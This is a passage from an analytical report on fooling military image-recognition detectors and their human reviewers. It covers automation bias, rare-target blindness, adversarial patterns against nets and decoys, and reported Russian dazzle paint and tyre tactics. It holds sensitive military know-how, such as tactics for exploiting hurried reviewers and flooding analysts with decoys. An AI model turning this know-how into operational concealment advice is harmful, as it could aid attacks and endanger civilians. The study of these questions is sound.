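People also miss large and strange things when they are busy looking for something else. Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small lumps that might be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, and an eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

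If radiologists can overlook a gorilla while looking for something else, analysts counting vehicles might overlook a garish pattern. The comparison is weaker when the pattern is painted on a lorry, because the analyst is looking for lorries. The analyst will probably see the lorry but may not remark on the paint, so even a garish pattern could stay secret.

A patch on the ground beside a vehicle is more like the gorilla. A computed pattern on a roof or tarpaulin is too, if the analyst is following cars on the road.

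Long experience may make an analyst more or less likely to notice something unexpected. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports that none of the novices who searched the same kind of scan noticed the gorilla, so the radiologists did better, and that skilled basketball players notice a gorilla in a basketball video more often than beginners do. But it concludes that expertise can also increase this kind of blindness.

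*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review from 2024, notes that radiologists who find one abnormality become less likely to find others in the same image. An analyst who opens a picture because the detector flagged one lorry may similarly confirm that lorry and miss a second one at the edge of a wood. Anyone judging human review by the number of flagged pictures checked would then overestimate how well it protects against hidden vehicles.

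### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer may notice that something is wrong and still accept the machine's answer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as relying too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. They conclude from case studies, including US Army and Navy air-defence incidents, that this bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

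The largest experiment in a military setting used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. How people treated the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

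A short course on a new detector may give an army's reviewers a little knowledge of it. If the pattern holds for them, the course could make them trust the detector more than they would with no training. But the participants did not identify aircraft for a living, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone. The experiment also measured how advice changes people's judgements, not what share of a detector's errors a trained analyst would miss.

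Researchers later tested people closer to those who will do this work. In May 2025, they gave a similar task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared their answers with those of 702 people from the general public. Defense One (2026) reports that almost 80 percent of cadets called AI exciting, compared with 62 percent of the public, and that cadets were about twice as likely to worry about dangerous consequences. Horowitz told the outlet that the study suggests training against automation bias could be effective. His caution is fair, because cadets differ from the public in more than their training, and a survey task does not reproduce the conditions of a night shift with several video feeds.

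In both experiments the adviser offered an identification, which people could accept or reject. This resembles checking a decoy that the detector has labelled a tank. When the detector misses a hidden lorry, it draws no box, and the reviewer defers to it by not searching the picture. The rarity of such misses encourages this deference, since a reviewer who has learned that unflagged pictures are nearly always empty has a good reason to hurry through them.

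### How long do reviewers look, and at what?

Official statements mostly concern who makes the decision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that could mean an hour studying raw video or a glance at a cropped picture.

A targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Colleagues may have studied the imagery before it reached him, so each target may have received more than 45 seconds of human attention.

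In April 2024, +972 Magazine published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suggested target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military replied that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both statements can be true, because officers may not follow directives in practice. Lavender used data about people rather than pictures of vehicles, so the account is better evidence of how quickly officers approved targets than of how well anyone could find a lorry in an image.

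Both times are much longer than the three to five seconds Fleck and Mitroff give for inspecting a bag at an airport. Forty-five seconds is within the range they give for radiologists, who train for years to read one kind of image and still miss cancers. That would be enough time to notice strange paint on a vehicle in the middle of the screen, if the screen shows the vehicle and not just a symbol on a map.

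The information reviewers see may matter more than how many seconds they have to review it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as moving sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system, leaving people to concentrate on larger choices and hand over the technical details. An odd patch on a roof and a mismatch between camera and radar data are both technical details, so a commander who carefully weighs the legality of a strike may be working from a summary that omits them.

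### What haste does to the value of a disguise

If reviewers hurry, an attacker has less reason to make a pattern look ordinary. In the earlier worked example, when a person reviewed every scene, the vehicle survived 8 percent of the time with the loud pattern and 35 percent with the ordinary-looking one.

If haste halves both chances of noticing, to 45 and 15 percent, the loud pattern's survival rate rises to 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 percent, and the ordinary pattern's rises to 0.5 × 0.85, or about 43 percent. The disguise then gives the attacker no advantage, even though a person still looks at every scene. Halving the reviewer's chance of noticing a pattern has the same effect on survival rates as having the reviewer check only half the scenes.

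The claim that attacks must look innocuous therefore depends on both whether people review and how well. An attacker who knows that the enemy's analysts are overworked might sensibly choose a stronger but more conspicuous pattern. But the attacker can rarely be sure of this, and a single attentive analyst can expose the method.

An ordinary appearance helps an attacker most against an attentive reviewer when the object's presence would not surprise anyone. A careful reviewer will still recognise a lorry in standard army paint. But the reviewer has no reason to question the detector if it
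 labels a plainly painted lorry as civilian, or if a decoy tank looks right and stands where tanks usually stand. The reviewer needs other evidence to settle these cases, such as a thermal image that shows whether the tank's engine is warm, because studying the picture for longer will not settle them.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The correction key is the simplest remedy, and it worked well for people who answer within seconds. A review tool could let analysts call back the last few pictures with one keystroke. But this only helps those who half-noticed the object, and later researchers have found the effect of rarity hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and co-workers to reduce it, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one helped people detect more rare targets.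 It used short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right, but it also raised the number of false alarms.

Supervisors can get a similar effect by slipping test pictures with known targets into normal work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested this with people looking for a letter T among Ls. Test trials spread through the session, each followed by feedback, reduced misses. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter grew the more often it appeared in the tests.

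Because of this limit, if the test pictures contain only plain green lorries, analysts may get better at finding those and no better at finding lorries with adversarial patterns. The test set would need vehicles with many kinds of pattern, including greyscale patterns and patterns not yet seen in use. It would also need vehicles that the detector had missed, because analysts don't practise searching for a target when a box already marks it.

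Evidence from medical images is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases did not improve the detection of cancers over having two people read each scan. A second reader doubles the labour, so an army with millions of detections a day could use one for only a small share of them. Two readers who have learned to trust the same detector may also both skip the same picture.

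Motivation may help too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports gains from both methods. False feedback would be awkward to use on intelligence staff, who need to know how reliable their own judgements are. Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better procedures to counter automation bias. Practice with adversarial images might also help. Zhou and Firestone's participants got better at matching images resembling television static to the machine's labels as the session went on, though they saw only eight images.

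Another approach is to show reviewers where sensors disagree. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues suggested comparing detectors. A radar that detects a vehicle where the camera's detector finds none would give a similar warning. No one has shown that this approach improves reviewers' performance, but the research on rare targets gives a reason to expect that it would.

In the earlier example of a million pictures, the detector missed 1,000 vehicles among the 989,000 pictures it didn't flag. If a radar picked up 600 of those vehicles and wrongly reported one in half a percent of the empty scenes (4,940 false alerts), analysts would have 5,540 conflicts between radar and detector to check. About 11 percent of these would contain a vehicle, compared with 0.1 percent of the pictures in a random spot check. At ten seconds each, checking the conflicts would take 15 hours, while the spot check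 would take 55. Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed between 10 and 19 percent of targets when one display in ten contained one. At those rates, analysts would find roughly 490 to 540 vehicles by checking the conflicts and fewer than 20 in the spot check.

These numbers are invented, and a radar that false-alarmed ten times as often would overwhelm the analysts with alerts. The attacker may also use a net that hides the vehicle from radar, so that both sensors miss it. The display must show the evidence behind each conflict. Danks warns that the system may not keep the camera image when sensors do some of the processing themselves. Without that image, the analyst can see that the two results conflict but can't tell which is right.

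## If people must be fooled too, why not use ordinary camouflage and decoys?

A crew can already hide a lorry from people by parking it in a barn, driving it under trees or throwing a net over it. A closed barn hides the lorry from both the analyst and the detector, and the crew needs no computer or knowledge of the enemy's software. If an attack on image recognition has to deceive people anyway, the attacker might as well start with a method that does so and then check whether the detector misses the lorry too. Armies would then seldom need adversarial patterns.

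### Cheaper ways to the same result

Zhang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in their RAND study. They found that attacks meant to hide objects are difficult to design and deploy, and they write that there are often less expensive, more practical and more effective methods that do not exploit AI.

Zhang and colleagues make their clearest argument about radar. An attacker can add noise or false information anywhere in a radar image by using a transmitter with digital radio frequency memory, which stores incoming radar pulses and sends back altered copies. This could hide objects from analysts as well as from software, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it makes "no operational sense" for an attacker to add noise that fools only the AI.

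The argument is sound if a method that fools both observers is available at a similar cost, but that is not always the case. These transmitters have to track the radar sensor very accurately, and the RAND team left their effectiveness to a separate study. The team also rejected three other ways of hiding from radar. A mountain or large building hides a vehicle only from certain directions, and the attacker does not control where the radar is. Interference from power lines might hide small objects, but only if they stay put near the lines. Radar-absorbing paint is too expensive for most things on the ground.

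The study's only direct comparison between an adversarial attack and cruder methods used voice recordings. The team altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and tested how often a program still identified the speaker.

| Alteration | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10 percent considerably impaired speaker recognition, and a human listener would not notice the change. The comparison with adversarial noise was not quite fair, however, because the noise came from a method for fooling programs that transcribe speech, not programs that recognise speakers. The crude alterations also left clear statistical traces, while recordings with adversarial noise were much harder to tell from untouched ones, so an attacker who wanted to avoid detection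 might prefer the noise even though it was the weaker attack.

The team made no such comparison for images. It filmed the Jeep with and without printed patterns but never under a net, so its preference for ordinary methods against cameras is based on how badly the patterns performed. When the team added the patterns digitally, detection of the Jeep fell to nearly zero, but the printed patterns worked only while the drone flew low. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at realistic surveillance distances, the attacker would need patterns at least the size of football fields, which is enough material to cover the vehicle many times over.

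They also object that an attacker needs to know a lot about the enemy's model, whereas a crew can put up a net without knowing anything about the model. Their own results suggest that this matters less than the physical difficulties. In a test on small digital pictures, an attacker who knew everything about a classifier cut its accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 percent. For the Jeep, the team computed the patterns with complete knowledge of the detectors, and the printed versions failed anyway.

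### Camouflage made for eyes can fail against detectors

The main reason is that camouflage designed for people may not work on a detector. This matters most where people review only what the detector flags. An analyst scanning a wood might overlook a lorry under a net, but if the detector draws a box around it, the analyst will look again and probably find it.

The Belgian armed forces presented their new camouflage clothing on 1 April 2022. The Belgian Royal Military Academy ran a photograph from that day through YOLOv5, which detected the soldiers with about the same confidence as it detected the defence minister beside them. The academy calls the clothing's effect on the AI "totally negligible" and cites the example to explain why it needs its €400,000 project on camouflage against AI.

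This photograph is a poor test because soldiers at a presentation of new clothing are supposed to be visible. Anyone looking at the picture would presumably find them as quickly as the minister. To show that camouflage works on people but fails on a detector, the academy would need pictures in which people overlook the soldiers. It could place them at the distance where half of observers miss them and count how often YOLOv5 finds them, both in the new clothing and in plain green. It would also need many pictures rather than one, since a detector's confidence can change when a soldier turns or kneels.

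Hübner and Schwegmann, who work on camouflage against AI at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, make a stronger claim in *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage for counter-AI reconnaissance* (2023). They write that neural networks have become quite efficient at detecting camouflaged objects that people would easily overlook. They took this as their starting point and did not set out to test it.

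### Do people and detectors miss the same things?

If people and detectors had trouble with the same scenes, ordinary camouflage would work against both. Researchers at TNO and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam have compared the two because trials with human observers are slow and expensive, and a detector that camouflage hindered as much as it hinders people could replace some of those trials. Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet (2022), in *Measuring the dynamics of camouflage in natural scenes using convolutional neural networks*, reported close agreement between the two for a soldier moving through a rural scene.

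*A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025) is a later, more detailed study with more mixed results. The researchers used the standard version of YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector. They digitally placed a man in photographs of Dutch sand dunes and of Amsterdam. His suit was either a single colour or a blotchy pattern, with colours taken from either the dunes or the city.

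Six people, including two of the study's authors and none with a military background, looked at 64 of these pictures four times each. They pressed a key when they spotted the man, which gave a search time. Then they looked well away from him and slowly moved their gaze closer until they could just tell that he was a person. The farther their gaze was from him at that point, the more he stood out.

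In a second test, the same six people looked at 14 stills from a film of a man in the standard Dutch woodland uniform walking through a forest. The table gives the rank correlations between the detector's confidence and the two human measures.

| Pictures | Correlation with search time | Correlation with how much the man stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Man added to photographs | −0.65 | 0.76 |
| Man filmed in a forest | −0.30 (not statistically significant) | 0.58 |

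A negative correlation with search time indicates agreement, because people found the man faster when the detector was more confident. In the forest, people found him within about 0.5 to 0.75 seconds in every still, so the detector had little difference in search times to predict.

Differences in distance probably explain much of the higher correlations. The man was close in some photographs and far away in others, and a tiny figure is hard for both people and detectors to find. A person and a detector could therefore rank the photographs in nearly the same order and still differ on which suit hid him better.

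Both the detector and people had more difficulty when the suit's colours matched the background. The detector's average confidence was 0.63 with matching colours and 0.77 without. People took 0.88 seconds to find the man in matching colours in the dunes, compared with 0.67 seconds otherwise, and 0.94 seconds in the city, compared with 0.86.

The detector's results matched people's less closely for pattern. The detector's confidence averaged 0.85 for the plain suits and 0.55 for the blotchy ones. The blotches made the man stand out slightly less to people, but had no significant effect on how long they took to find him.

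One blotchy suit in strongly contrasting dune colours was particularly hard for the detector to spot at close range, even in the city, where the colours didn't match the surroundings. Van der Burg and colleagues suspect that the blotches made an arm or another part of the body appear to be missing. The detector apparently needed most of the body to be visible, while people could recognise the man from less.

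A detector can fail where people do not, so an army cannot test its camouflage on one and assume that the result holds for the other. But nobody had designed that suit to fool a detector. A computer had generated random blotches and coloured them like the dunes. A bold but otherwise ordinary camouflage pattern may sometimes have part of the effect of an adversarial pattern by accident.

Simple fieldcraft also worked on this detector. In the forest film, it missed the man when he squatted, and it did much worse when he was partly behind a tree. Van der Burg and colleagues acknowledge that newer detectors are better at finding partly hidden people, so a current military system might not make these mistakes.

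The agreement on colour is useful for designing ordinary camouflage. *Evolving camouflage* (Van der Burg, Toet and Hogervorst, 2023) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps those that score highest, to search for the colours that best hid a soldier from a YOLO detector. The best colours for one particular spot differed from the best colours for the whole scene, because the background changes from place to place. Tests with human observers confirmed the results. Colours found using the detector also worked on people because matching the background makes a soldier harder for anyone to see. An adversarial pattern may instead exploit a weakness that only the detector has.

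TNO has also planned a broader comparison of people and AI. Its undated letter to volunteers, *Doelherkenning* ("target recognition"), describes a two-hour search for camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets, during which special glasses record the volunteers' eye movements. TNO wants to know whether distance, background and type of camouflage affect people and AI in the same way, and to have a benchmark for tracking AI's progress over the coming years. The letter predates the experiment, so it contains no results.

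### Where the vehicle stands

The choice of pattern may make less difference to human observers than camouflage designers hope. In *Mapping Parameter Space Using Human Detection Metrics*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Duijnhouwer (2026) had 32 people without military experience search for an armoured vehicle in about 18,000 computer-generated pictures of a grassy clearing with trees behind it. The vehicle's camouflage varied in patch size, how far the patches stretched sideways, how ragged their edges were, and how much extra pattern masked the area around the windows.

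Duijnhouwer counted a picture as difficult if the person took more than five seconds to find the vehicle or failed to find it. About 20 percent of the pictures were difficult. Distance mattered far more than anything about the pattern. At nearly all locations within 175 metres, fewer than a fifth of the pictures were difficult. From about 250 metres, where the trees began, often more than half were. The masking around the windows, meant to hide a telltale feature, mostly made the vehicle easier to find.

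He then used these results to pick four patterns, ranging from the predicted best to the predicted worst, and had 12 people search for the vehicle in 150 new scenes. The pattern predicted to be worst was the easiest to find, but the choice of pattern accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the results.

Moving the vehicle back to the trees did more to hide it than any of the patterns, which supports the objection when a crew can choose where to park. When it can't, Duijnhouwer's results offer some support for adversarial patterns. If one arrangement of green and brown patches hides a vehicle from people about as well as another, an army loses little by letting a computer arrange the patches to defeat a detector too. However, Duijnhouwer did not run a detector on his pictures, and he tested only one kind of pattern in one simulated landscape.

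### Designing for two observers

Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, treats camouflage as a trade-off between fooling people and fooling AI. He argues that the features that make an object stand out to people do not carry over to AI, because the features a model uses depend on its training data and are hard to discover. He proposes examining models with LIME and Grad-CAM, two techniques that show which parts of a picture influenced a model's answer. A designer could use this information to make AI recognition harder, test the result on human observers with existing methods, and look for the best compromise.

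The more scenes the enemy's people review, the more weight the effect on people should get in that compromise.

Hübner and Schwegmann try to avoid the compromise by extending dual attribute adversarial camouflage, a published technique meant to evade both AI and people. They want it to confuse several networks without becoming less effective against people, and they have reported the first tests of two approaches.

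The trade-off can also change with the viewpoint. *Evaluation of dual attribute adversarial camouflage and counter-AI reconnaissance methods* (2023) notes that most tests of such patterns use edited photographs in which the pattern directly faces the camera. It therefore maps the distances and viewing angles at which this camouflage still works. A net that covers the whole lorry works from more sides, so a test with the pattern facing the camera would overstate how well the pattern compares with the net.

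### Flooding the reviewers with decoys

The objection is strongest for decoys meant to draw fire where a person must approve each strike. An inflatable tank can fool both the detector and the analyst without any computing, while a computed pattern on a flat board fools only the detector.

Decoys meant only to waste reviewers' time are a more open question. The RAND study describes this option but does not test it. Zhang and colleagues left deception to future work because of limited time, limited resources and their sponsor's preference. They conclude that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic research implies, but that conclusion covers only attacks that hide objects.

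Such a test would have to measure how much of the analysts' time each decoy wastes relative to what it costs. As an invented example, suppose a group of analysts has ten hours a day, or 36,000 seconds, to check detections. If they can dismiss a patterned board in two seconds, the attacker needs 18,000 detections of boards to fill their day. If a good inflatable tank takes ten minutes, because someone has to compare it with earlier pictures and thermal images, 60 detections are enough. One inflatable then wastes as much time as 300 boards, so boards are the better choice only if each costs less than 1/300 as much as an inflatable, including the labor of putting it out. Both kinds of decoy lose their value once analysts have marked the spot, unless the attacker keeps moving them.

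The defender could respond to a flood of false positives by raising the confidence score that a detection needs before anyone sees it. That would reduce the workload, but the detector would miss more real vehicles. Decoys can therefore help hide vehicles even if no analyst mistakes a decoy for a tank. They also take up time that analysts might have spent on spot checks, which makes a conspicuous adversarial pattern less risky for the attacker.

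### What a computed pattern adds

The earlier worked example, which compared a loud pattern with an ordinary-looking one, can be extended to two camouflage nets, one plain and one with an adversarial pattern printed in the net's usual colours. The numbers are again invented. The plain net fools the detector 45 percent of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary-looking pattern on paint, but only 15 percent of the people who see the scene notice the vehicle. The patterned net fools the detector 60 percent of the time, and the same share of people notice the vehicle.

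| Method | Fools the detector | Viewers who notice the vehicle | Survival with full review | Survival with a 2 percent spot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud pattern | 80% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary-looking pattern on paint | 50% | 30% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Plain net | 45% | 15% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Patterned net | 60% | 15% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

If the patterned net is not an option, the ordinary-looking paint is the best choice only when people review between about 53 and 61 percent of scenes. With less review, the loud pattern does better because it is a stronger attack, and with more review, the plain net does better because it conceals more effectively. The range would be wider if making the paint look ordinary weakened the attack less.

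The patterned net beats the plain one at every level of review, because it also affects the detector without weakening the concealment. It is uncertain whether a real net could do this, since the pattern would have to survive the fabric's folds and sagging, and the camera would have to be close enough to resolve it.

An army has little use for a computed pattern on anything it can put in a building or under dense trees, where neither the human operator nor the software can see it. The pattern is more useful on a vehicle that has to cross open ground, where there is no cover and a net gets in the way, because rearranging the usual paint doesn't hinder movement. It would mainly help against drones that fly low enough for their cameras to resolve the paint, and only if it works on the enemy's detector. Large aircraft parked in the open are another candidate because they are hard to cover with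 nets.

A pattern can also help after ordinary concealment has failed, if it makes a self-guided weapon lose track of the tank in the last seconds of flight. But smoke could do that too, and it blocks both the operator's view and the weapon's camera.

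## What has happened on battlefields?

In the last days of May 2026, photographs of Russian army lorries painted in black-and-white stripes began to circulate on Telegram. The stripes are obvious to anyone who looks at the lorries, so they are a direct test of the claim that an attack has to look innocuous where people review the imagery. If the stripes protect the lorries, a conspicuous pattern can be useful even in a war where people still approve the strikes.

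### The striped lorries

Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, reports that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express described one of the lorries on 30 May. Two days later, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, distinguished two patterns on heavy Ural and KamAZ lorries. One has broadly straight, zebra-like stripes, and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. He could not tell whether the crews had used black paint or had only added white to the usual very dark green.

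Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, The Telegraph reported that such strikes had quadrupled between February and May. The Telegraph also cited the monitoring group Tochnyi, which had located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

One of the drones involved is the Hornet, an American design that reportedly costs $4,600 to $6,000. Its maker is Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to an El Mundo article relayed in Dnes.bg's *Руската логистика под прицела на дронове* ("Russian logistics in the drones' sights"). The Telegraph reported that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian military targets, and that the drone is linked to its operator through the Starlink satellite network.

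RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, describes the Hornet drone's reported "choose-and-forget" attack. The operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then guides itself into it. This could let one operator oversee several drones at once.

### Why unfamiliar paint might work

RFE/RL notes that dark green paint and the "Z" symbol of the invasion would be obvious cues for a detector trained on Russian vehicles. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at the Belgian military academy, told the broadcaster that dazzling patterns would certainly affect the performance of a drone's detector if its training pictures contained none. He added that military software has to stay narrow, because a detector trained on army buses should not start reporting school buses. A narrow detector is safer for civilians, but new paint may also confuse it more easily.

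Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, reached the same conclusion, saying that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures the model was trained on. The stripes would then work without anyone computing them, because the crew only needs a pattern absent from the detector's training data.

Defense Express was much more doubtful. It pointed out that image-recognition software doesn't rely on the estimates of speed, heading and distance that dazzle camouflage was meant to spoil in the First World War. The weapons also differ. A torpedo of that period ran towards where the crew that fired it expected the ship to be, so a wrong estimate of the ship's speed could make it miss, but a drone can correct its course until it hits.

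This shows that the original reason for dazzle paint doesn't apply to drones. It doesn't affect De Cubber's and Humphreys's argument, because they expect the paint to prevent recognition and don't mention misjudged speed.

*Issue 37* of the newsletter The Under Reported War raises a more relevant objection, that the stripes will probably fail because recognition software looks for a target's shape and ignores its colours. But a detector has to find the shape in the picture, and strong contrasts inside an outline can interfere with that. In the Dutch study of camouflage suits, blotches lowered the detector's confidence without significantly slowing human observers, though this does not show that stripes work on lorries.

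Some Russians also had doubts. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes the Russian channel Military Informant, which said the paint was meant to stop AI drones from identifying targets. The channel thought the paint was unlikely to affect current software, but added that only using it in practice would show whether it did.

### What the operator sees

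Defense Express also argues that if an operator has a striped KamAZ in the crosshairs, the paint will probably have little effect "beyond a possible psychological one", as quoted in SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era 'Dazzle' Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026). Humphreys agrees that a person can easily see through the disguise. They disagree less than it first appears, because Humphreys is discussing what the software does before the operator has found the lorry, while Defense Express is discussing what the operator does afterwards.

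Before then, the stripes can help if the operator has several drones to watch and relies on the software to search. Newdick presumes the paint is meant for this phase. He thinks such schemes are really only valuable where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the lorry, even through a camera.

If an operator does look, the stripes put the crew in more danger. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads that Ukraine has been attacking. From a distance, an operator may be unsure whether a plain green lorry belongs to the army or a farm, and may leave it alone. Stripes remove that doubt because, as Newdick notes, nothing else on the battlefield would look like a striped lorry, so an operator could treat it as hostile by default.

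The stripes' effect on the final approach depends on how the drone follows its target. Some software compares each video frame with the last and doesn't need to recognise the object as a lorry. Bold stripes might help such software by giving it sharp edges to follow. If the drone keeps running its detector to confirm that the target is a lorry, the stripes could make it lose the target after the operator has chosen it. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, says that Hornets use AI-assisted targeting in this last phase but doesn't say which method they use.

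It is also unclear how much the drones do by themselves. RFE/RL reports that some experts have suggested the Hornet can find and strike targets completely autonomously. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told the broadcaster that a human always authorises strikes and that AI may help with parts of the process. Both could be right, since an army can own a drone that can attack alone and still require an operator's approval. In July, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, still described battlefield drones as flown by remote operators.

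If Brave1's account is accurate, the stripes can't protect a lorry that an operator has already seen, unless they disrupt the drone's final approach. They may still protect a lorry that the software failed to flag. Their value depends largely on how often operators find targets for themselves, which Brave1 did not say.

### Thermal cameras

Many drones also carry thermal cameras, which record heat. Defense Express argues that paint would not affect these cameras and that an operator using one might not notice the stripes. Branka Marijan, who studies military technology at the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the camouflage would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on heat.

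The stripes would then matter little at night, since they would neither confuse a detector trained on thermal images nor attract the operator's attention. By day they might still be partly visible in thermal images, because dark paint gets hotter in the sun than white paint.

Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said that whether the stripes work depends on how the drone combines its two kinds of camera, and on whether the paint reduces the lorry's heat signature or is used with separate thermal camouflage. If the drone flags a vehicle whenever either camera finds one, a warm engine is enough to give the lorry away despite the stripes. If both cameras have to agree, the stripes could still prevent a detection.

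### Retraining and repainting

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. He said Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again.

Thousands of images may be easier to obtain than it seems. Newdick notes that developers can train such software rapidly in a digital environment. An engineer with a digital model of a KamAZ could cover it in stripes and render it from every angle without waiting for more photographs from the front. The stripes also gave Ukraine early warning, because pictures of them spread widely on social media within days. A new shade of green would probably not have attracted that attention.

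Russia can respond by varying the paint. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be for software to cope with an endless supply of patterns. He recalls Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, warning that programmers could spend a lot of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern arrived. But rather than study one pattern at a time, engineers could render lorries in hundreds of random patterns, which might train the detector to rely less on paint.

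Alternatively, they could train drones to look for the stripes, as Newdick suggests. This might work well against a pattern that has already appeared, as it did for Van Etten's patch finder. But Marijan warns that software trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Software trained on stripes might also flag pedestrian crossings and road barriers.

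RFE/RL says the swirling pattern may be a sign that the paint designs are already evolving. It is doubtful that Russia was responding to retrained software, because Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, only days after the first reports. Different crews may simply have tried different designs.

A later disguise took the opposite approach and imitated a civilian lorry. UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает* ("And the 'zebra' doesn't help") cites a Defense Express report that residents of northern Crimea had seen an army Ural with a blue cab, an orange body and welded-on parts that made it look like a dump truck. The driver, a soldier, wore civilian clothes. Only the black military number plate gave the lorry away, and a drone operator would struggle to see that from the air.

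This disguise requires no knowledge of the enemy's software, and it could deceive both the operator and the detector. The operator sees a dump truck on a road where dump trucks are expected, and a detector that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles may well label it civilian. The disguise fits the critics' advice far better than the stripes do. It also endangers the drivers of real dump trucks, because operators who learn of the trick have less reason to spare them. Defense Express says that disguising military vehicles and soldiers as civilian directly violates international humanitarian law.

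### Tyres, painted outlines and shaded ships

Outside observers believe Russia had already tried other ways of confusing image recognition. Several of these cases involve missiles with image-matching seekers, which compare the view from the missile's camera with stored pictures of the target and can do so without a person watching. The table lists who or what each measure could plausibly deceive.

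| Measure | A person | A detector | An image-matching seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped lorries | No, the paint attracts attention | Possibly, until retraining | Little relevance to a moving lorry |
| Army lorry disguised as a dump truck | Yes, especially from the air | Probably, if it separates military from civilian lorries | Little relevance to a moving lorry |
| Tyres on aircraft | No | Yes, for many models, according to Moore | Possibly |
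| Painted outlines of aircraft and submarines | Only in poor imagery or at a glance | Possibly | Possibly |
| Shaded warships | Possibly, from a small boat | Possibly | Possibly |

In about August 2023, Russian crews began laying tyres on the wings of bombers and strike aircraft. Newdick's outlet, The War Zone, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse the seekers of Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones. In September 2024, during a discussion of AI models and data, Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of trouble for computer vision. She said that many models have difficulty identifying an aircraft as an aircraft when there are tyres on top of its wings.

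Newdick thinks Moore's remark confirms his outlet's theory. It is good evidence that tyres can disrupt detectors, since Moore's position gave her access to people who test them. It is weaker evidence of what Russia intended, and it doesn't show that a missile ever missed because of the tyres. A seeker that matches stored pictures works differently from a detector that has learned what aircraft look like in general. Tyres could disturb both, but the remark, as Newdick quotes it, was about computer vision models.

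People could still recognise a bomber with tyres on it. The War Zone published a satellite picture of one at Engels air base from 28 August 2023, with a caption that identified both the aircraft, a Tu-95MS, and the tyres. Looking strange is also less of a problem for a parked bomber than for a striped lorry on a shared road. Ukraine already knew that bombers used Engels, so the tyres revealed little except the method. Once a missile is on its way, there may also be nobody watching who could notice that the tyres look odd.

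RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted decoy outlines of submarines and aircraft at their bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. A flat outline casts no shadow and gives off no engine heat, so an analyst with a sharp picture or a thermal image should recognise it as a fake, though it might fool one who had only a blurred satellite picture. To divert a missile in flight, the outline only has to resemble the missile's stored picture of its target more closely than the real aircraft does. Tyres on the real aircraft could help by making it look less like that picture.

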